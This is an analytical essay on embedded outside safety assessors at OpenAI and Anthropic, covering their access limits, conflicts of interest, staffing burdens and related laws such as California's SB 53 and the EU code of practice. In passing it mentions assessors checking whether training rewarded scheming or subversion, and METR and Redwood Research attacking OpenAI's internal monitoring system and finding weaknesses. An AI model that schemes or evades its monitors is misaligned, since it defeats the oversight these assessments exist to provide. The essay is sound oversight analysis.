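The rule about what staff say could keep important information from readers. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo Research that her team ignored a warning for three weeks. Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it. The team's messages from those weeks would be the obvious evidence, but according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, the assessors have no access to Slack, where employees write to each other. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know what had been left out.

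METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can study versions of the model saved along the way. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on an assessment of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and improve them, and will publish some of what it learns.

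### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics say this is much less than employee-like access. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. She argues that employees can tell assessors what they have failed to ask about. Mother Jones, an American magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

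OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

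The critics are right about the promise, because an employee doesn't need permission to talk to most of her colleagues. But under the agreements, OpenAI is now giving assessors much of what Apollo Research called for in July. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model can't rule out scheming, and that an outsider should examine saved versions of the model, the training data, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo also said it intended to carry out such assessments itself, so it had an interest in recommending them, though its reasoning doesn't depend on who does the work.

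Anthropic has granted METR broader terms, but its terms aren't better than other developers' in every case. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and when Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, it had not settled what Faculty could see or report. The evaluators' letter also cites messages of support from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but these commit their companies to much less than a signed agreement would.

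### When a firm assesses its own work

Auditors call it "self-review" when someone judges work they helped to produce. A firm that helped build a safeguard will look bad if the safeguard fails. Even if everyone involved is honest, the firm will tend to test for the dangers it had in mind when it designed the safeguard. Most of the published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke had passed their inventors' own tests.

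OpenAI's assessors come close to having this problem, in different ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research worked together on a training method meant to reduce scheming, and OpenAI said it had renewed the partnership and would explore new directions for such training. Apollo Research must now judge whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion. If OpenAI used the joint method on the models in question, Apollo Research would be assessing a process it helped design.

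Goodfire's position is clearer, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings and will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public would need another organisation to judge whether the improvements worked.

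METR's work on monitoring is easier to defend. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. A tester who finds a weakness has no stake in the system being sound, so METR can attack the same system again. It would have such a stake if it designed the repairs and then certified them.

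Accenture raises a commercial version of the problem. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI and, with Anthropic, expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. The evaluators' letter rules out assessors with other significant business with the developer. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI will improve its evaluations. That may be true, but a consultancy that sells AI projects would also lose business if it found the models unsafe.

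Apollo Research bars employees from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. This would exclude someone who owned shares in OpenAI, but not a researcher who was attached to a method she invented. A complete ban on assessing past clients would go too far, because it might leave nobody with the necessary skills. A developer could instead have a particular safeguard assessed by a firm that had no part in building it. In OpenAI's case, Transluce or METR could assess the anti-scheming method while Apollo Research handled the other evaluation questions.

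### Pressures that remain without payment

METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, though developers give it free access to their models. It has its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in six months. But El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros* notes that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned its links to people and investors around Anthropic. Stricter rules about past employment would also exclude much of the expertise, because people who have never worked at a leading developer are less likely to know how one trains its models.

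The evidence is better that evaluators' need for access puts pressure on them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after comments from OpenAI. They disclosed this, stood by their findings, and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their drafting and redactions. A developer therefore doesn't have to threaten evaluators to influence what they publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost".

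Assessors may also lack the time or the staff to judge what they see. Six people working 37 hours a week for four months could read about 3,800 transcripts at one an hour, if they did nothing else. Anthropic's widened search for cyber incidents covered 481 million. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers gave much of the reading to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a leading developer and that their findings will cover only the areas they had time to reach.

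Money alone won't fix this quickly. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Assessors can, however, state what they examined and what they couldn't. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, proposes common principles for reporting evaluations by developers, outside firms, government agencies and academics. These principles could make it easier for readers to tell a thorough assessment from a brief one.

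### Embedded contractors and embedded assessors

A nuclear operator can count some embedded contractors towards its own capability because it supervises them like employees. An embedded assessor may work beside a contractor, but she can't accept that kind of supervision and remain independent. If a developer's managers set her daily tasks, they could steer her away from the weakest part of the safety case.

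Suppose an Anthropic manager is short of people to check a new evaluation and asks two of the METR team to help. They have the skills and the access. But if they approve the evaluation, METR can no longer give an independent opinion of it, and Anthropic gets used to being two reviewers short. When METR's agreement ends, Anthropic has neither an independent opinion nor enough reviewers of its own. A developer should therefore plan its staffing as if the outside assessors weren't there.

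The developer can still learn from outside assessors. An assessor may explain how she found a flaw, and the developer's engineers can use her method in their own tests. It becomes a problem when the engineers stop running those tests because they expect the assessor to do it.

A researcher from Goodfire could be an embedded contractor if OpenAI managed her like an employee. OpenAI could then count her towards its own capability, but it should not also present her work to the public as an independent assessment.

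### The staff an assessor depends on

Outside assessment adds work for the developer's own experts. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps in the data. Anthropic's July search had a similar gap. In both cases, the assessors needed someone at the developer who knew which records existed and where they were.

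Much of the evidence exists only because employees produced it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research relied substantially on non-public evidence. This included Anthropic's internal tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the models. If Anthropic had employed nobody able to design those tests or run the survey, METR would have had far less to review.

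The requests also take time to answer. If each of six assessors makes five requests a week and each request takes an employee three hours, the developer needs 90 hours of staff time a week, or between two and three full-time people. They can't all be administrators, because some requests will be about why the team changed a reward signal halfway through training, which only a researcher who was there can answer. For other requests, a lawyer and someone who knows what competitors have already worked out will have to decide whether a passage reveals a trade secret.

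These people can be hard to replace. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI later fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He has since argued that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get real employee-level access and are not simply hired for a specific job. Whatever the reasons for his dismissal, a successor would have to learn what the assessors had already seen and which questions OpenAI had yet to answer.

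The developer also needs people who can act on the findings. After METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, an engineer had to understand each one, repair it, and check that the repaired monitor didn't raise so many false alarms that staff ignored it. Someone must also be able to challenge the assessor, because outsiders make mistakes. A developer that accepts every recommendation because nobody on its staff can evaluate them is not an intelligent customer.

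### What laws and public commitments require

Developers signed all these agreements voluntarily and can let them lapse. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters points out that the one-page text doesn't specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI cites its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and no one could use the text to show that those agreements are too narrow. Because the accord doesn't specify a method, it also leaves the staffing of reviews to the developer.

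California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its protections against them. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply while using them very little. The framework must also cover internal governance, but the law doesn't set a minimum level of in-house expertise.

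Compulsory audits go further, because an auditor whom the law requires is harder to dismiss than one on a four-month pilot. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI auditors in 2026. But a developer that releases a model every two months makes about six release decisions between annual audits, and its own staff have to get each of them right. The developer could also hire consultants to prepare for the audit instead of keeping its own experts, unless the auditor has to examine the developer's competence, as ONR's inspectors do.

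The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring both outside judgement and inside expertise. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which makes them responsible for evaluating models that pose "systemic risk" and for reducing that risk. Signatories promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and that the people responsible for managing systemic risk will have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer with no competent evaluators of its own would struggle to keep these promises, but the code doesn't require a register of safety posts like the nuclear baseline.

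Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own evaluations. The code makes two exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptably safe. It can also go without them if it searched early and failed to find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because METR is struggling to recruit, developers may need the second exception more often than its drafters expected.

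How well outsiders can evaluate a developer under any of these rules will depend on their access. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control over AI systems. It argued that this could undermine the EU code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If a law requires a developer to hire an assessor but doesn't specify what the assessor may see, the developer will settle that in the contract.
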